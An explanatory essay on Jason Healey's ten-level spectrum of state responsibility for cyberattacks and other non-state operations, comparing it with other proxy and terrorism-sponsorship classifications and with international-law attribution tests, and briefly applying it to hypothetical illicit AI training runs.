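# Degrees of state responsibility for non-state attacks and illicit operations, and their use for illicit AI training

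## The ten levels of state responsibility

State responsibility for non-state operations is the extent to which a government must answer for harm that private people, such as hackers, armed groups or smugglers, do to other countries from its territory. The government of the country they work from, called the host state, may be fighting them, failing to stop them, choosing to ignore them, helping them or giving them orders. Scholars have built several scales to grade this involvement. The best known has ten levels of state responsibility for cyberattacks and was created by Jason Healey, who directed the Cyber Statecraft Initiative at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. It first appeared in a journal article, *The Spectrum of National Responsibility for Cyberattacks* (2011), and then in a policy brief, *Beyond Attribution* (2012).

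An analyst who wants to identify an attacker usually starts with the attacking machine, then tries to learn who controls it and whom that person works for. Any of these steps can fail, because it is easy to hide on the internet and the machine's owner often doesn't know it is attacking anyone. Healey used the term "attribution fixation" for the belief that nobody can judge which nation was behind an attack until forensic analysts have identified the machines. He argued that a president may need to know "who is to blame?" more than "who did it?", and can sometimes answer the first question without answering the second. He therefore proposed to work from the top down, and to hold nations responsible for major attacks that start on their territory or that their citizens carry out.

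On its own, that proposal seems crude, because a government would be "responsible" whether its police were chasing the hackers or it was paying them. The ten levels distinguish between these cases.

### Beijing in 1999 and Estonia in 2007

One of Healey's examples does not involve computers. In May 1999, during the Kosovo war, NATO bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Crowds in Beijing then besieged the American embassy and threw stones at it. Healey points out that the US government did not need to know who threw which stone to hold the Chinese government accountable for what was happening outside the embassy.

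Reporting from the time supports him about the blame but leaves the degree of responsibility less clear. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *A protest China's leaders can use*, security forces watched the crowd hurl rocks and stepped in only to keep foreign reporters from filming. Police had put up signs with arrows marking the route, and a student said that the authorities at one university were providing free buses. In ADST's archive of American diplomats' oral histories, an eyewitness remembered two busloads from each major university, with similar banners and slogans, and thought that Communist Party officials had organised the whole thing. But the Los Angeles Times' *Demonstrators Besiege U.S. Missions in China* described hundreds of police forming human chains, several ranks deep, to hold the crowd back. Vice President Hu Jintao praised the protesters' patriotism on television,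 but according to the text in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Strong Protest by the Chinese Government Against The Bombing*, he promised support for "all lawful activities of protest", which hardly seems to include stone-throwing.

The second example made the problem famous. In April 2007 the Estonian government moved a Soviet war memorial, the Bronze Soldier, out of the centre of Tallinn. For three weeks afterwards, a flood of junk traffic knocked out the websites of ministries, banks and newspapers. This was a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which the attacker makes many hijacked computers call on one website until it collapses. The traffic came from most of the world's countries. Healey writes that investigators traced it to 178 countries, while *2007 cyber attacks on Estonia*, a case study from NATO StratCom COE, a research centre that serves the alliance, reports one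 to two million hijacked computers in 175 jurisdictions.

Traces that seemed to identify a source were of little use. Estonia's foreign minister announced on 1 May that the attacks had come from particular computers in Russian government agencies, including the president's administration, but NATO StratCom COE considers it most likely that somebody had hijacked those machines too. The Moscow Times' *Estonia Fines Man Convicted of Cyber Attack* reported the following year that the only person convicted was a 20-year-old, who was fined 17,500 kroons (about $1,635) for organising an attack on the website of the party that led the governing coalition.

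The case looks different when we ask Healey's question. Of those 175 jurisdictions, 174 helped Estonia deal with the attacks, and Russia did not. Russian officials kept making hostile statements. Estonian prosecutors asked their Russian counterparts for legal assistance on 10 May, under a treaty between the two countries, and the Russians refused on 28 June. The Russian government had a chance to help find the attackers and declined, though this doesn't show that anyone in Moscow started the attacks. A policymaker can act on that refusal without knowing who the hackers were.

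### The levels in order

Healey's definitions are now a set of tags in MISP, a platform where security teams share threat information. *'Patriotic Hacking' Is No Exception* (Healey and Grinberg, 2022) restates them more briefly and applies them to the war in Ukraine. The levels are listed below from least to most responsible.

1. State-prohibited. The government will help to stop the attack, which may start on its territory or merely pass through its networks. Police who take a hijacked server offline on the day a foreign colleague reports it put their country here.
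2. State-prohibited-but-inadequate. The government is cooperative and would stop the attack, but cannot. An example would be a country that wants to arrest a gang of hackers and has no law against hacking.
3. State-ignored. The government knows about the attacks and, as a matter of policy, takes no official action. It may share the attackers' aims and even tip them off. Healey and Grinberg put here the NATO and EU governments that stayed quiet in 2022 while their citizens joined in attacks on Russian websites.
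4. State-encouraged. Third parties control and conduct the attack, and the government urges them on as a matter of policy. A state newspaper might run an editorial calling the hackers patriots.
5. State-shaped. Third parties still control and conduct the attack, but the state gives some support, such as informal coordination between the group and like-minded officials. A security service might encourage its own staff to spend their evenings hacking alongside the volunteers.
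6. State-coordinated. The government "suggests" targets, timing or other details, usually out of public view, and may add technical help. An official who passes a volunteer group a list of websites and a date is coordinating it.
7. State-ordered. The government directs proxies to conduct the attack on its behalf, as when a ministry hires a criminal gang to shut down a neighbour's electricity company.
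8. State-rogue-conducted. Members of the government's own cyber forces attack without the knowledge or approval of the national leadership. A junior officer who strikes back at foreign hackers behind a superior's back would be a small case of it.
9. State-executed. The government attacks as a matter of policy, with cyber forces under its direct control: an intelligence service breaks into a foreign ministry on orders.
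10. State-integrated. The government combines outside attackers and its own forces under common command, and chooses the targets, timing and tempo. Army hackers and hired criminals might work through one target list in one operation.

Healey sorts governments by whether they ignore, abet or conduct an attack, which roughly corresponds to levels 1 to 3, 4 to 7, and 8 to 10. ("Ignore" fits level 1 poorly, because the government there is helping the victim.) *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025), from the European policy institute Interface, also draws the important line between levels 3 and 4, counting an operation as "state-backed" from level 4 upwards. The step from 3 to 4 can be as small as a speech or an editorial, but it is easy to observe because encouragement usually has to be public to work. Officials would prefer to hide most of the help that separates levels 5 and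 6 from level 4, which makes it harder to prove.

The scale starts at level 1 because, under Healey's definition, even a fully cooperative government bears a small share of responsibility for attacks that use insecure machines on its soil. The 174 jurisdictions that helped Estonia would therefore be at level 1, or at level 2 where their help fell short. The remaining dispute is over Russia's level.

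That argument is still unresolved. Healey and Grinberg think the 2007 attacks were "likely only state-encouraged", since the Kremlin seems to have voiced support for the attackers without guiding them. NATO StratCom COE judges that Russia probably worked through "trusted, yet deniable, assets" such as criminal gangs and patriotic groups, which would mean level 6 or 7. It bases this mostly on the pattern of events: a second, more sophisticated wave began on 4 May, the attacks all stopped at once on 19 May, and they coincided with other hostile measures, such as the sudden closure of rail links for alleged repairs.

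*Nashi Activist Says He Led Estonia Cyberattacks*, in The Moscow Times, offers some support for the lower placement. In it, Konstantin Goloskokov, a member of the pro-Kremlin youth group Nashi, said that he had led several dozen "IT specialists" against Estonian websites in late April and that they had acted on their own. But he had a strong motive not to implicate his patrons, and the late April attacks were only the first wave. The attacks' abrupt stops are equally weak evidence for the higher placement. Estonia's president had noticed that the attacks would stop at exactly midnight, and his country's computer emergency team told him that this was how long somebody had paid for. Somebody paid, then, but the timing doesn't show who. Russia's refusal to cooperate puts it at level 3 at least, and its officials' rhetoric makes level 4 likely, but any higher placement relies on inference from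 timing.

The Beijing case also shows that levels apply to individual acts, not to governments. If officials supplied the buses, the banners and the route, the march was state-coordinated or close to it, but the stone-throwing may not have been. The eyewitness in the ADST archive remembered a peaceful start, with embassy staff coming to the gate to accept petitions, before the marchers turned hostile as the afternoon went on. One could correctly grade the demonstration at level 6 and the violence at level 3.

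A government can also change level while an operation is running. On 26 February 2022, two days after Russia's full-scale invasion, a Ukrainian minister announced an "IT Army" of volunteers who would take their tasks from a channel on the messaging service Telegram. On 28 February the volunteers attacked the website of the Moscow stock exchange, and the minister celebrated in public. CCDCOE's *Cyber vigilantism in support of Ukraine* (2022), a legal analysis from a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Tallinn, describes the IT Army as a creation of the Ukrainian government, which also coordinated it to some extent. Healey and Grinberg put Ukraine at level 6 or above at the start. By September they found little sign that officials were still choosing targets and thought Ukraine might have dropped to level 4, though the ministry kept posting tallies of the websites the volunteers had disrupted.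 Part of their evidence was weak, because it came from a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official who told one of them that there was "no coordination", and an official would say that at either level.

Near the top of the scale, even a successful investigation may not settle the level. In *Russian intelligence ramps up cyber pressure on the West*, the Estonian Information System Authority reports that investigators of later intrusions into Estonian government systems identified three officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, including the head of a unit. An Estonian court issued international arrest warrants for all three in autumn 2024. This is about as specific as attribution gets, and it fits level 9. Strictly, though, names and ranks show only that the attackers were state personnel. Level 8 also involves state personnel, but ones acting at odds with the national leadership,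 whether they are a few junior officers or a whole bureaucracy. One would want evidence of the officers' orders to rule it out.

### Attribution, proxies and willingness

"Attribution" has three meanings in this field, which are often confused. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), a joint report by Chinese and European lawyers, distinguishes them. Technical attribution is forensic work on where an operation came from, how it ran and what equipment it used. Political attribution is a public declaration, often based on intelligence, that a state is to blame. Legal attribution treats an act as the state's own under the international rules on state responsibility. In Estonia, the technical work identified a vast number of hijacked computers, the foreign minister made the political attribution within days, and no international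 court ruled on the legal question.

Healey's scale is a tool for political attribution. It helps decide whom to hold to account and how firmly, and he does not offer it as a legal test. Some of his definitions still borrow legal language. He calls the attackers at levels 7 and 10 "de facto agents" of the state, and he expects that an international court could well hold a state liable for the rogue units of level 8. But a government can be at level 4 or 5 without the law treating the attack as its own. This matters because, as Chen and colleagues stress, political attribution alone cannot justify countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts, short of force, that the law permits in response to another state's breach.

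In the stricter sense, a proxy is a non-state actor that acts for a state, or acts to the state's benefit with its help. This covers the outsiders at levels 5, 6, 7 and 10. Many writers use the word more loosely. *Holding cyber proxies to account* (Hakmeh et al., 2026) applies it to criminal groups, companies and hacktivists working under "varying degrees of state direction, tolerance or alignment", which includes gangs that a government has merely left alone. In the stricter sense, such a gang is not a proxy, and its host state is at level 3. The looser usage is partly reasonable, since a gang that its host government tolerates may take care to attack only that government's enemies. But it also lets writers use a term like "Russian proxy" without specifying which of five or six levels they mean.

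Levels 2 and 3 differ in whether the government is unable or unwilling to stop the operation. An unable government would stop it but lacks the means. An unwilling one has the means but does not use them, which is toleration if it also knows about the operation. Healey's wording blurs this distinction by including the "political will" to use laws and tools among the things a level 2 government may lack. Suppose a government has a good cybercrime law and competent police but makes no arrests because the hackers have powerful friends. It could claim level 2 under that wording, but most people would call it unwilling and put it at level 3. The distinction affects the choice of remedy, because training and equipment may help a government that lacks the means to act but are wasted on one that is unwilling.

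Both kinds of failure bear on due diligence, a state's duty to take reasonable steps against harm to other states from its territory, whoever causes it. Healey and Grinberg think that Russia arguably breached this duty in 2007 by doing so little against the attacks. They also cite the non-binding norms for conduct in cyberspace that every member of the United Nations accepted in 2021, including one that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts of this kind. Whether a state has violated that norm therefore depends largely on what it knew.

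### The presidential call

Healey illustrates the scale with an imagined telephone call in which the American president asks the Russian president to help stop an attack coming from Russia. The American president does not have to prove, or even claim, that the Russian government is behind the attack. Russia then moves up the scale or stays at the bottom, depending on what its president says and does next.

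Healey's definitions make it fairly easy to match each possible reply to a level. If the Russian president agrees and the attack stops, Russia is at level 1. If he says Russia would like to help but can't, he is claiming level 2, and the natural next step is to offer Russia the means to help. Turning down that offer would make the claim harder to believe. A flat refusal means level 3, and a refusal with some praise for the hackers means level 4.

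The call also gives the government the knowledge of the attacks that level 3 requires. After the call, a Russian president can no longer say that nobody in Moscow had noticed, so the same inaction counts more heavily against the state. American presidents have since made requests much like this imagined one. Healey and Grinberg recall that in July 2021 Joe Biden told Vladimir Putin that the United States expected action against ransomware gangs (criminals who lock up a victim's data and demand payment) on Russian soil, even if the state was not sponsoring them.

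The method works much better at the bottom of the scale than at the top. A government that ignores the hackers and one that directs them can both reply that they know nothing and can do nothing. A government at level 7 could even call off its own proxies when asked and appear to be at level 1. Refusal is therefore good evidence that a government is at level 3 or above, but it gives little indication of which level.

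### Difficulties and later use

Healey concedes several difficulties with the idea. The most awkward for an American author is that the United States was itself a leading source of attacks, so a rule that nations must answer for what leaves their networks would apply to it as much as to Russia. He could reply that a country can be a source of attacks and still be at level 1, provided that its government helps when asked. There is some precedent for applying the rule at home. In 2003, before the invasion of Iraq, the FBI warned sympathetic American hackers that attacks on the enemy's behalf would still be felonies. Healey has also applied the scale to his own side. In 2022, he and Grinberg criticized silent NATO and EU governments by rating them at level 3.

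Healey also grants that the idea can excuse censorship. A government that must answer for everything its citizens send abroad has a respectable reason to monitor and filter all of it, and the governments most eager to do so are seldom the ones most worried about foreign victims. His definition of level 1 weakens this excuse somewhat, because he admits there that no nation can ensure the good behaviour of tens or hundreds of millions of computers at all times. If so, the scale can fairly require only a decent response when something goes wrong, not total control of a network, though censors can still cite the scale.

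The scale caught on slowly. In November 2012, TaoSecurity Blog's *Spectrum of State Responsibility* warmly recommended Healey's chart but added that nobody seemed to be using its terms. By 2025, Interface defined its whole subject using them.

The ten levels could also be applied to illicit AI training. Several proposals would ban or limit large training runs, the long computations that produce an AI model, and would measure a run's size by its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. As of December 2026, no international ban of this kind is in force. If one were, somebody might train a model in breach of it, and other governments would have to judge how responsible the host state was. Its officials might have been unaware of the data centre, known about it but lacked the means to close it, deliberately left it alone, or supplied the chips. These cases call for very different responses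 but could look much alike from abroad.

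## Other scales and what they measure

Healey devised the ten levels to work out whom to blame for an attack. Other researchers have classified the same relationships between states and non-state groups for other purposes, such as explaining why governments hire hackers, tracking a criminal market or deciding how to respond to a terrorist group's backers. Their categories only partly match Healey's levels, and the mismatches help show how many different factors Healey combined into a single number.

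### Three ways to sort hackers

Tim Maurer, a former senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, sorted proxies by how tightly a government controls them. *Projecting Power*, Mannan's (2020) review of Maurer's book *Cyber Mercenaries* (2018), describes his three types. In delegation, a government hands a task to an agent and controls it closely. In orchestration, it gives money, tools or intelligence to a group that already shares its aims, and controls the group less. In sanctioning, the government knows what the group is doing and lets it continue. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, adds that the government's inaction must in effect enable the group's activities. "Sanctioning" can also mean imposing penalties, so the phrase "passively supporting", which Maurer (2018) used in *Cyber Proxies and Their Implications for Liberal Democracies*, is clearer.

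Maurer's example of delegation is the American military's Cyber Command, which hires private companies. Their staff must be US citizens with top-secret clearance and can't work remotely, and some sit in the same building as the officials they serve. His example of orchestration is Iran, where the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of the armed forces, gave resources to hackers who were already politically active. His example of sanctioning is Russia, including the 2007 attacks on Estonia. That would put Russia at about level 3, lower than Healey and Grinberg put it and much lower than NATO StratCom COE did.

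Maurer's scheme leaves out several of Healey's levels. Maurer counts someone as a proxy only if the government that benefits has knowingly enabled the attack, which excludes cases where the government is unaware of the hackers or is trying to stop them. The scheme also leaves out levels 8 and 9, where the state's own staff do the hacking.

Maurer and Healey also seem to disagree about control, because "responsible" can mean either answerable or careful. Maurer recommends that other governments follow the American practice, since a tightly controlled contractor is less likely to do something reckless. On Healey's scale, tighter control moves a government up. A government that watches its contractors closely is both more careful and more answerable for what they do, but the ladder measures only how answerable it is.

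A second classification covers links between officials and criminals. *Dark Covenant 3.0* (2025), by Recorded Future, a company that sells intelligence on cyber threats, describes three kinds of link between Russian cybercriminals and the Russian state: direct associations, indirect affiliations and tacit agreement. The company introduced these categories in 2021 and applied them again in 2023, after the invasion of Ukraine. The report aims to describe what it calls a "managed market", in which the state protects the criminals it finds useful and gives up others.

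The channel alone does not show who is using whom. Recorded Future's analysts report that senior criminals gave the intelligence services data, carried out tasks for them, and used bribes and political connections to stay out of trouble. A hacker who takes orders from an intelligence officer and one who pays that officer to look away both deal with the state directly. The first relationship suggests level 7, but the second may be no more than level 3, because the officer may be cheating the government as well as the victims.

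The tacit category raises a different doubt, because a gang may go unpunished simply because the police cannot find it. Recorded Future holds that a lack of serious punishment often signals tolerance or approval from the Kremlin. This inference is reasonable for Russia, whose police do arrest hackers when it suits the state, but it would be much weaker for a country with hardly any cyber police. Recorded Future treats arrests and prisoner exchanges as indicators of Russian priorities, not as proof.

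The third approach is to sort by the kind of group. Hakmeh, Moynihan and Prakash (2026), in *Holding state-sponsored hackers and other cyber proxies to account*, wanted to know which penalties and disruptions would work against which Russian proxies. They distinguish six categories:

- outsiders whom the intelligence services commission for particular operations
- criminal groups that the state tolerates
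- mercenaries and contractors
- hacktivists who share the Kremlin's views
- companies that knowingly rent out servers or other services to attackers
- people who run influence operations, who may also belong to any of the other categories

Hakmeh and colleagues warn against reading the list as "a neat linear sequence" from close control to none. The hacktivists on it are largely self-directed, but they occupy a middle position because their attacks have generally served Russian aims and media channels linked to the state have publicised the attacks. Effects can therefore move a group up the list even when nobody gives it orders.

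The same thing happens in their grades of control, where "medium control" covers both ransomware gangs that the state tolerates and contractors that the intelligence services pay. The services can specify a contractor's target and withhold its fee, while a tolerated gang mostly has to avoid Russian victims. If both are under medium control, the grade reflects a group's usefulness to the state as well as the state's power over it, and doesn't show who chose the target.

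### Which part of the state

Research on terrorism also covers who inside a country sponsors it, which the hacking scales mostly leave out. *The Changing Nature of State Sponsorship of Terrorism* (Byman, 2008) first divides sponsorship into active and passive, with three types of each.

The strongest active type is control, as when Syria created a Palestinian group, al-Sa'iqa, to undermine Yasser Arafat. In coordination, the group has its own agenda and the state steers it. Pakistan did this with militants fighting India in Kashmir, using money, weapons and training to influence their choice of targets. The weakest is contact, where a government keeps a channel open in case it proves useful. Iran reportedly did this with Sunni jihadists it barely cooperated with.

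The first passive type is knowing toleration. Syria let fighters organise on its soil after the American invasion of Iraq because it wanted them to flourish. The second is unconcern or ignorance. Canada let supporters of the Tamil Tigers, who were fighting the government of Sri Lanka, raise money with little interference, partly because it did not see the group as a threat to itself. The third is incapacity, and Byman's example is the Lebanese army, which was too weak to confront Hezbollah. But Byman defines passive sponsorship as "deliberate inaction", and an army that would lose the fight has not deliberately chosen inaction. Calling Lebanon a sponsor on that ground makes it sound guiltier than his own description does.

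Byman then records separately who the main actor is: the central government, a bureaucracy acting on its own, or a private body such as a charity. He grades each pairing of a country with a group, so Iran has seven entries, Syria five and Pakistan four. Some of the marks have question marks.

Pakistan shows why Byman needed so many entries, because any single level would misdescribe most of its relationships with terrorist groups. By his account, it actively backed some groups, kept in contact with others, deliberately ignored more, and lacked the means to suppress some that it opposed. Some of the jihadists who benefited from this also fought the Pakistani state. President Pervez Musharraf had survived at least seven assassination attempts by the time Byman wrote.

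The PKK, a Kurdish group that fights Turkey, operated from northern Iraq, where the Kurdish regional authorities at least tolerated it and the central government in Baghdad had little power. Byman concluded that Washington had to deal with the Kurdish authorities. American diplomats relying on a single grade for Iraq would have gone to Baghdad instead.

### Five measurements in one number

These classifications rely on at least five different facts about a government:

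- **Knowledge:** what it knows about the operation.
- **Capacity:** whether it could stop the operation.
- **Intent:** what it wants to happen.
- **Material support:** what money, equipment, information or other practical help it gives.
- **Control:** how far it decides what the attackers do.

Healey's ladder measures different things at different levels. Levels 1 and 2 differ mainly in the government's capacity to stop attacks. Level 3 requires that the government know about the attacks and decide to do nothing. A government reaches level 4 by showing that it wants the attacks, level 5 by helping, and levels 6 and 7 by taking over more of the decisions. Levels 7 and 8 differ in whether the attackers are outsiders or state personnel. Evidence that settles one step is therefore often useless for the next. For example, a recording of a minister praising the hackers can establish level 4, but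 it doesn't show whether anyone paid them.

The five can also rank the same states differently. According to Middle East Quarterly, the types of supporter in Byman's earlier book, *Deadly Connections* (2005), include the "antagonistic" supporter, a state that backs a group in order to control it or weaken its cause. Such a state may give more help than a sincere supporter does. Another type, the weak supporter, has few resources to offer. The antagonistic supporter would rank above the weak one on material support but below it on intent.

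Even governments that only tolerate a group can have different motives, and Mannan gives three from Maurer's book. A government may fear a backlash if it suppresses a popular group, enjoy looking more powerful than it is, or find toleration easier to defend abroad than active help. A government that fears a backlash might be relieved to see the group gone.

Two invented countries, Arden and Belmar, show why this matters for policy. A ransomware gang in each country is attacking foreign hospitals. Each government knows the gang is on its territory, and each cabinet has decided to take no official action, so both are at level 3. The scores below run from 0 to 3. For intent, 0 means the government is determined to end the attacks and 3 means it wants them to succeed.

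| | Arden | Belmar |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 3: has the members' names and addresses | 1: knows only which city the gang works from |
| Capacity | 3: could arrest all of them this week | 1: could arrest a few, but lacks the skills to build a case against the rest |
| Intent | 3: wants the victims to suffer | 1: would like the attacks to end, but won't cross the gang's powerful friends before an election |
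| Material support | 1: warns the gang about foreign arrest warrants | 0: gives nothing |
| Control | 0: leaves every decision to the gang | 0: leaves every decision to the gang |

Foreign police could help Belmar a lot by sending evidence and investigators, and a modest reward or threat might be enough to outweigh the influence of the gang's friends. If they sent the same evidence to Arden, someone would probably leak it to the gang within a day. Arden's police don't need training, and foreign investigators would do better to keep their plans from them while diplomats applied pressure. Level 3 is the correct grade for both governments, but a response based only on the grade would go badly wrong in one of them.

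Adding up the scores would not help. A government that identifies and arrests its hackers on the day a victim complains would get 3 for knowledge and 3 for capacity, yet it belongs at level 1. Capacity makes a failure to act harder to excuse, but it is not a form of involvement, so it counts against a government only in combination with knowledge.

Arden and Belmar might also look alike from abroad for a long time. Byman found it hard to distinguish Yemen, which he thought was deliberately ignoring terrorist cells, from Jordan, where cells survived a fierce campaign against them. He does mention that Yemen cracked down on terrorists who opposed its own government and was more tolerant of those who operated abroad. This is a useful clue, because a government that can catch the militants it fears will struggle to claim that it is unable to catch the others.

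### The order of the levels

The ladder's order is most doubtful near the top. Leaders who order a proxy to attack (level 7) have more knowledge, intent and control than leaders whose own forces go rogue (level 8), yet Healey ranks them lower.

One argument for his order is that the state recruited and equipped the rogue unit and could have supervised it better, so it is fair to hold the state responsible for the damage. This is a good argument about who should pay, but it is less helpful to a foreign president deciding whom to call. Leaders who were unaware of an attack may stop it once they are told, while leaders who ordered it would learn only that it had been detected.

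The argument over the ISI, Pakistan's main intelligence service, also casts doubt on the order of the levels. The ISI reportedly passed resources to Islamist groups and tipped them off about government operations, and Byman asks whether it was acting for the Pakistani government or in defiance of it. William Milam, a former American ambassador, said that Musharraf had it firmly under control, and other officials noted that calling the agency "rogue" helped Musharraf's government keep Western goodwill. A government would have nothing to gain by hinting that its agency was rogue if level 8 were really the graver charge. Byman thinks that support for the Taliban and the Kashmir groups was official policy but that support for al-Qaeda's core was not, and he finds the situation less clear among junior officers.

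Swapping levels 7 and 8 would make the ladder a better measure of the leaders' guilt. But it would put a proxy operation between two kinds of operation by state personnel, whereas Healey's order mostly keeps outsiders and officials separate. Some inversion of this kind is hard to avoid when one ladder measures several things.

A smaller problem is that Healey's definitions of levels 4, 5 and 6 all include "recreational hacking", in which officials hack while off duty. If investigators trace an attack to an army officer's home computer, the finding is important, but it fits any of the three levels, depending on whether the officer's superiors cheered the attack on, helped with it or suggested the target. It may also fit level 8, if the leadership would have forbidden the attack.

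Healey's definitions allow each operation to be graded separately, which handles governments that treat different groups differently, but not agencies that disagree about the same group. For example, a country's police might be preparing to arrest a gang while its intelligence service is giving the gang passwords. For the same attack, the police's conduct would fit level 1 and the intelligence service's would fit level 5. An analyst could choose the higher level because the help is real, or wait to see which agency the leadership backs. Healey's scale has no rule for this, while Byman's separate column for the main actor at least records the problem.

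### The case for a rough scale

Anyone who objects to the ladder on these grounds needs to offer an alternative that a busy official can use. Giving five scores requires five findings, and the evidence is often too weak to support even one. Hakmeh and colleagues note that many incidents are never disclosed or are only partly visible, and that public evidence often shows that a group's attacks suit the state without showing that the state ordered them. An analyst with so little evidence would have to guess most of the five scores.

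Unlike an unordered list, an ordered scale also allows "at least" statements. It is useful to be able to tell a minister in one sentence that Russia was at level 3 or above over Estonia. But such statements depend on the order being sound. "Level 3 or above" works fairly well, while "level 7 or above" includes both leaders who ordered an attack and leaders who never heard of it.

The levels also don't have to be exact to be useful. TaoSecurity Blog described the chart as a "starting point" for debates about attribution. If one analyst places a government at level 3 and another places it at level 6, they can see that they disagree and ask whether one of them has evidence of coordination.

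The terrorism literature offers some support to both sides. Byman (2022), in *Understanding, and Misunderstanding, State Sponsorship of Terrorism*, proposes separating the criteria for sponsorship to create "multiple de facto lists", including an assessment of different forms of passive support. That is close to the case for five measurements, but he is criticizing the American government's list of state sponsors, on which a country either appears or doesn't. In 2008 he complained that this list put Iran and Syria together although the scale of their activities was quite different. A ladder with ten levels addresses that complaint, even if it doesn't address his others.

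Later work has used the ladder more coarsely than its ten levels allow. Interface uses it only to limit its study to "state-backed" operations, which it defines as level 4 or above. Interface then judges operations mainly by what they do, such as injuring people or interfering with an election, so confusing level 5 with level 6 would not affect the study. Its figures come from the European Repository of Cyber Incidents, a database with a simpler indicator of direct or indirect state responsibility. Of 268 incidents with such responsibility between January 2020 and June 2025, excluding the Russia–Ukraine war, 78 originated in China.

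Interface uses only one of the nine boundaries between Healey's levels. The choice is sensible because it excludes governments that only fail to act. But the problem with level 8 remains, since a rogue unit's attack counts as state-backed even though the national leadership has not backed it. The boundary also excludes Arden, even though its tip-offs are a form of help, because Healey's definition of level 3 allows for tip-offs.

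For a decision about a particular government, the easiest fix is probably to keep the level and add whichever facts are most in doubt or matter most. "Level 3, capacity unclear" is still short enough to say on the telephone, and the listener would know to find out whether the police could make the arrests before deciding whether to offer help or make a threat.

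## What courts require and what each finding permits

A foreign minister can't tell from a grade such as "level 3, capacity unclear" what her country may lawfully do to the government that received it. She may expel its diplomats whatever its level, but she needs a legal finding to stop honouring a trade agreement with it or to bomb a building on its soil. To reach that finding, lawyers use two questions rather than ten grades. They first ask whether the attack counts as the host state's own act. If it doesn't, they ask whether the host state broke a duty of its own by helping the attackers or failing to stop them. In several of the leading cases, judges held a government responsible for its own conduct towards the attackers but not for the attack itself.

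### When a private act becomes the state's own

The International Law Commission, a body of jurists that works for the United Nations, spent nearly four decades on the rules of state responsibility before it finished its *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). A state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Chen and colleagues report that courts and governments widely treat the attribution rules as customary law, which applies without a treaty. Five of them matter most here:

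- **Article 4** covers state organs, such as armies and intelligence services. It also covers a group that depends on the state so completely that it is merely the state's instrument, whatever domestic law calls it.
- **Article 5** covers private bodies that domestic law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a company with a legal mandate to defend national networks.
- **Article 7** keeps the state responsible when its organs, or bodies of that kind, exceed their authority or disobey orders, as long as they act in an official capacity.
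- **Article 8** covers private people who act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.
- **Article 11** covers private acts that the state later acknowledges and adopts as its own.

Article 7 removes most of the legal benefit of calling an agency "rogue". If a military officer uses official equipment to shut down a foreign power grid without permission, the shutdown still counts as the state's act. Blaming a disobedient ISI would not have given Pakistan's government a defence in court. Article 7 does not cover private conduct, such as an officer breaking into a bank's network purely for personal gain. In the previous section's example of the officer's home computer, a court would therefore have to decide whether the officer was acting in an official or a private capacity.

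Most arguments about proxies concern article 8, and the leading case predates it. In the 1980s the United States backed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. In the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), the judges found that the United States had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organised one of the contra forces. It had also selected leaders and played some part in planning operations and choosing targets. The judges still declined to treat the contras' alleged killings and kidnappings as American acts. To establish that they were, Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the violations took place.

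The same judges did hold the United States responsible for mines in Nicaraguan ports. An American agency paid the people who laid them, and also instructed and supervised them. The mine-laying therefore fits level 7, while most of the support for the contras fits levels 5 and 6. A government does not reach level 7 by giving money and weapons alone, however much it gives.

The United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set a lower threshold in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb. Some of the charges against him applied only if the war in Bosnia was international, so the appeals judges had to decide whether the Bosnian Serb forces were fighting for the government in Belgrade. They held in 1999 that a state's "overall control" of an organised armed group was enough. Under this test, the state must support the group, typically with money, training or equipment, and help to organise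 or plan its activities. It need not control the particular operation in which a crime takes place.

In 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, the International Court of Justice refused to adopt the overall control test for state responsibility. Belgrade had paid and equipped the Bosnian Serb army, which killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys around Srebrenica in July 1995. The judges found no proof that Belgrade had ordered the massacre or effectively controlled the forces that carried it out. They thought the overall control test stretched the link between a state's conduct and its responsibility too far, although they accepted it might be suitable for deciding whether a war was international.

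According to Chen and colleagues, most courts and scholars still require effective control. A minority would prefer overall control for cyber operations, because a state can arrange its help to stop short of controlling any one attack. But this looser test would be less useful against the many hacker collectives that have little or no command structure, because the tribunal designed it for organised armed groups.

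Level 6 is the hardest to place under either test. Chatham House, which published Hakmeh and colleagues' work on Russian proxies, holds that merely suggesting targets is not enough for attribution. But Chen and colleagues count a request as an instruction, even if it isn't very detailed. An official who sends a volunteer group a list of websites and a date has arguably made a request. The outcome could depend on the message's wording and whether the group felt free to ignore it.

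In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on Russia's conduct in eastern Ukraine, in a case brought by Ukraine and the Netherlands. Chatham House reports that the court held that the armed separatists became Russian state organs under article 4 once Russia had formally integrated them into its military hierarchy. After that, nobody has to prove who directed each operation. The court also held Russia responsible for shooting down Flight MH17 in 2014. It found no need to decide exactly who had fired the missile, because Russia was responsible for both its own soldiers and the separatists. This is close to Healey's argument that one can know who is to blame without knowing who did it. But the ruling followed years of evidence about a large, organised force, and it did not overrule the International Court of Justice's effective control test. For other proxies, the ruling mainly shows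 that a group can move from article 8 to article 4 when the state absorbs it.

### Approval after the fact

The fifth rule, adoption, comes from the International Court of Justice's judgment in *Case Concerning United States Diplomatic and Consular Staff in Tehran* (1980), which dealt with a siege much like the one in Beijing. On 4 November 1979 militants overran the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. The court divided the events into two phases. It found too little evidence that the militants had acted for Iran when they stormed the embassy. Afterwards, however, Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed the seizure, declared that most of the hostages would stay "under arrest" until the United States returned the former Shah and his property, and forbade negotiations. The court held that from then on the militants were agents of the Iranian state and the occupation was an act of that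 state.

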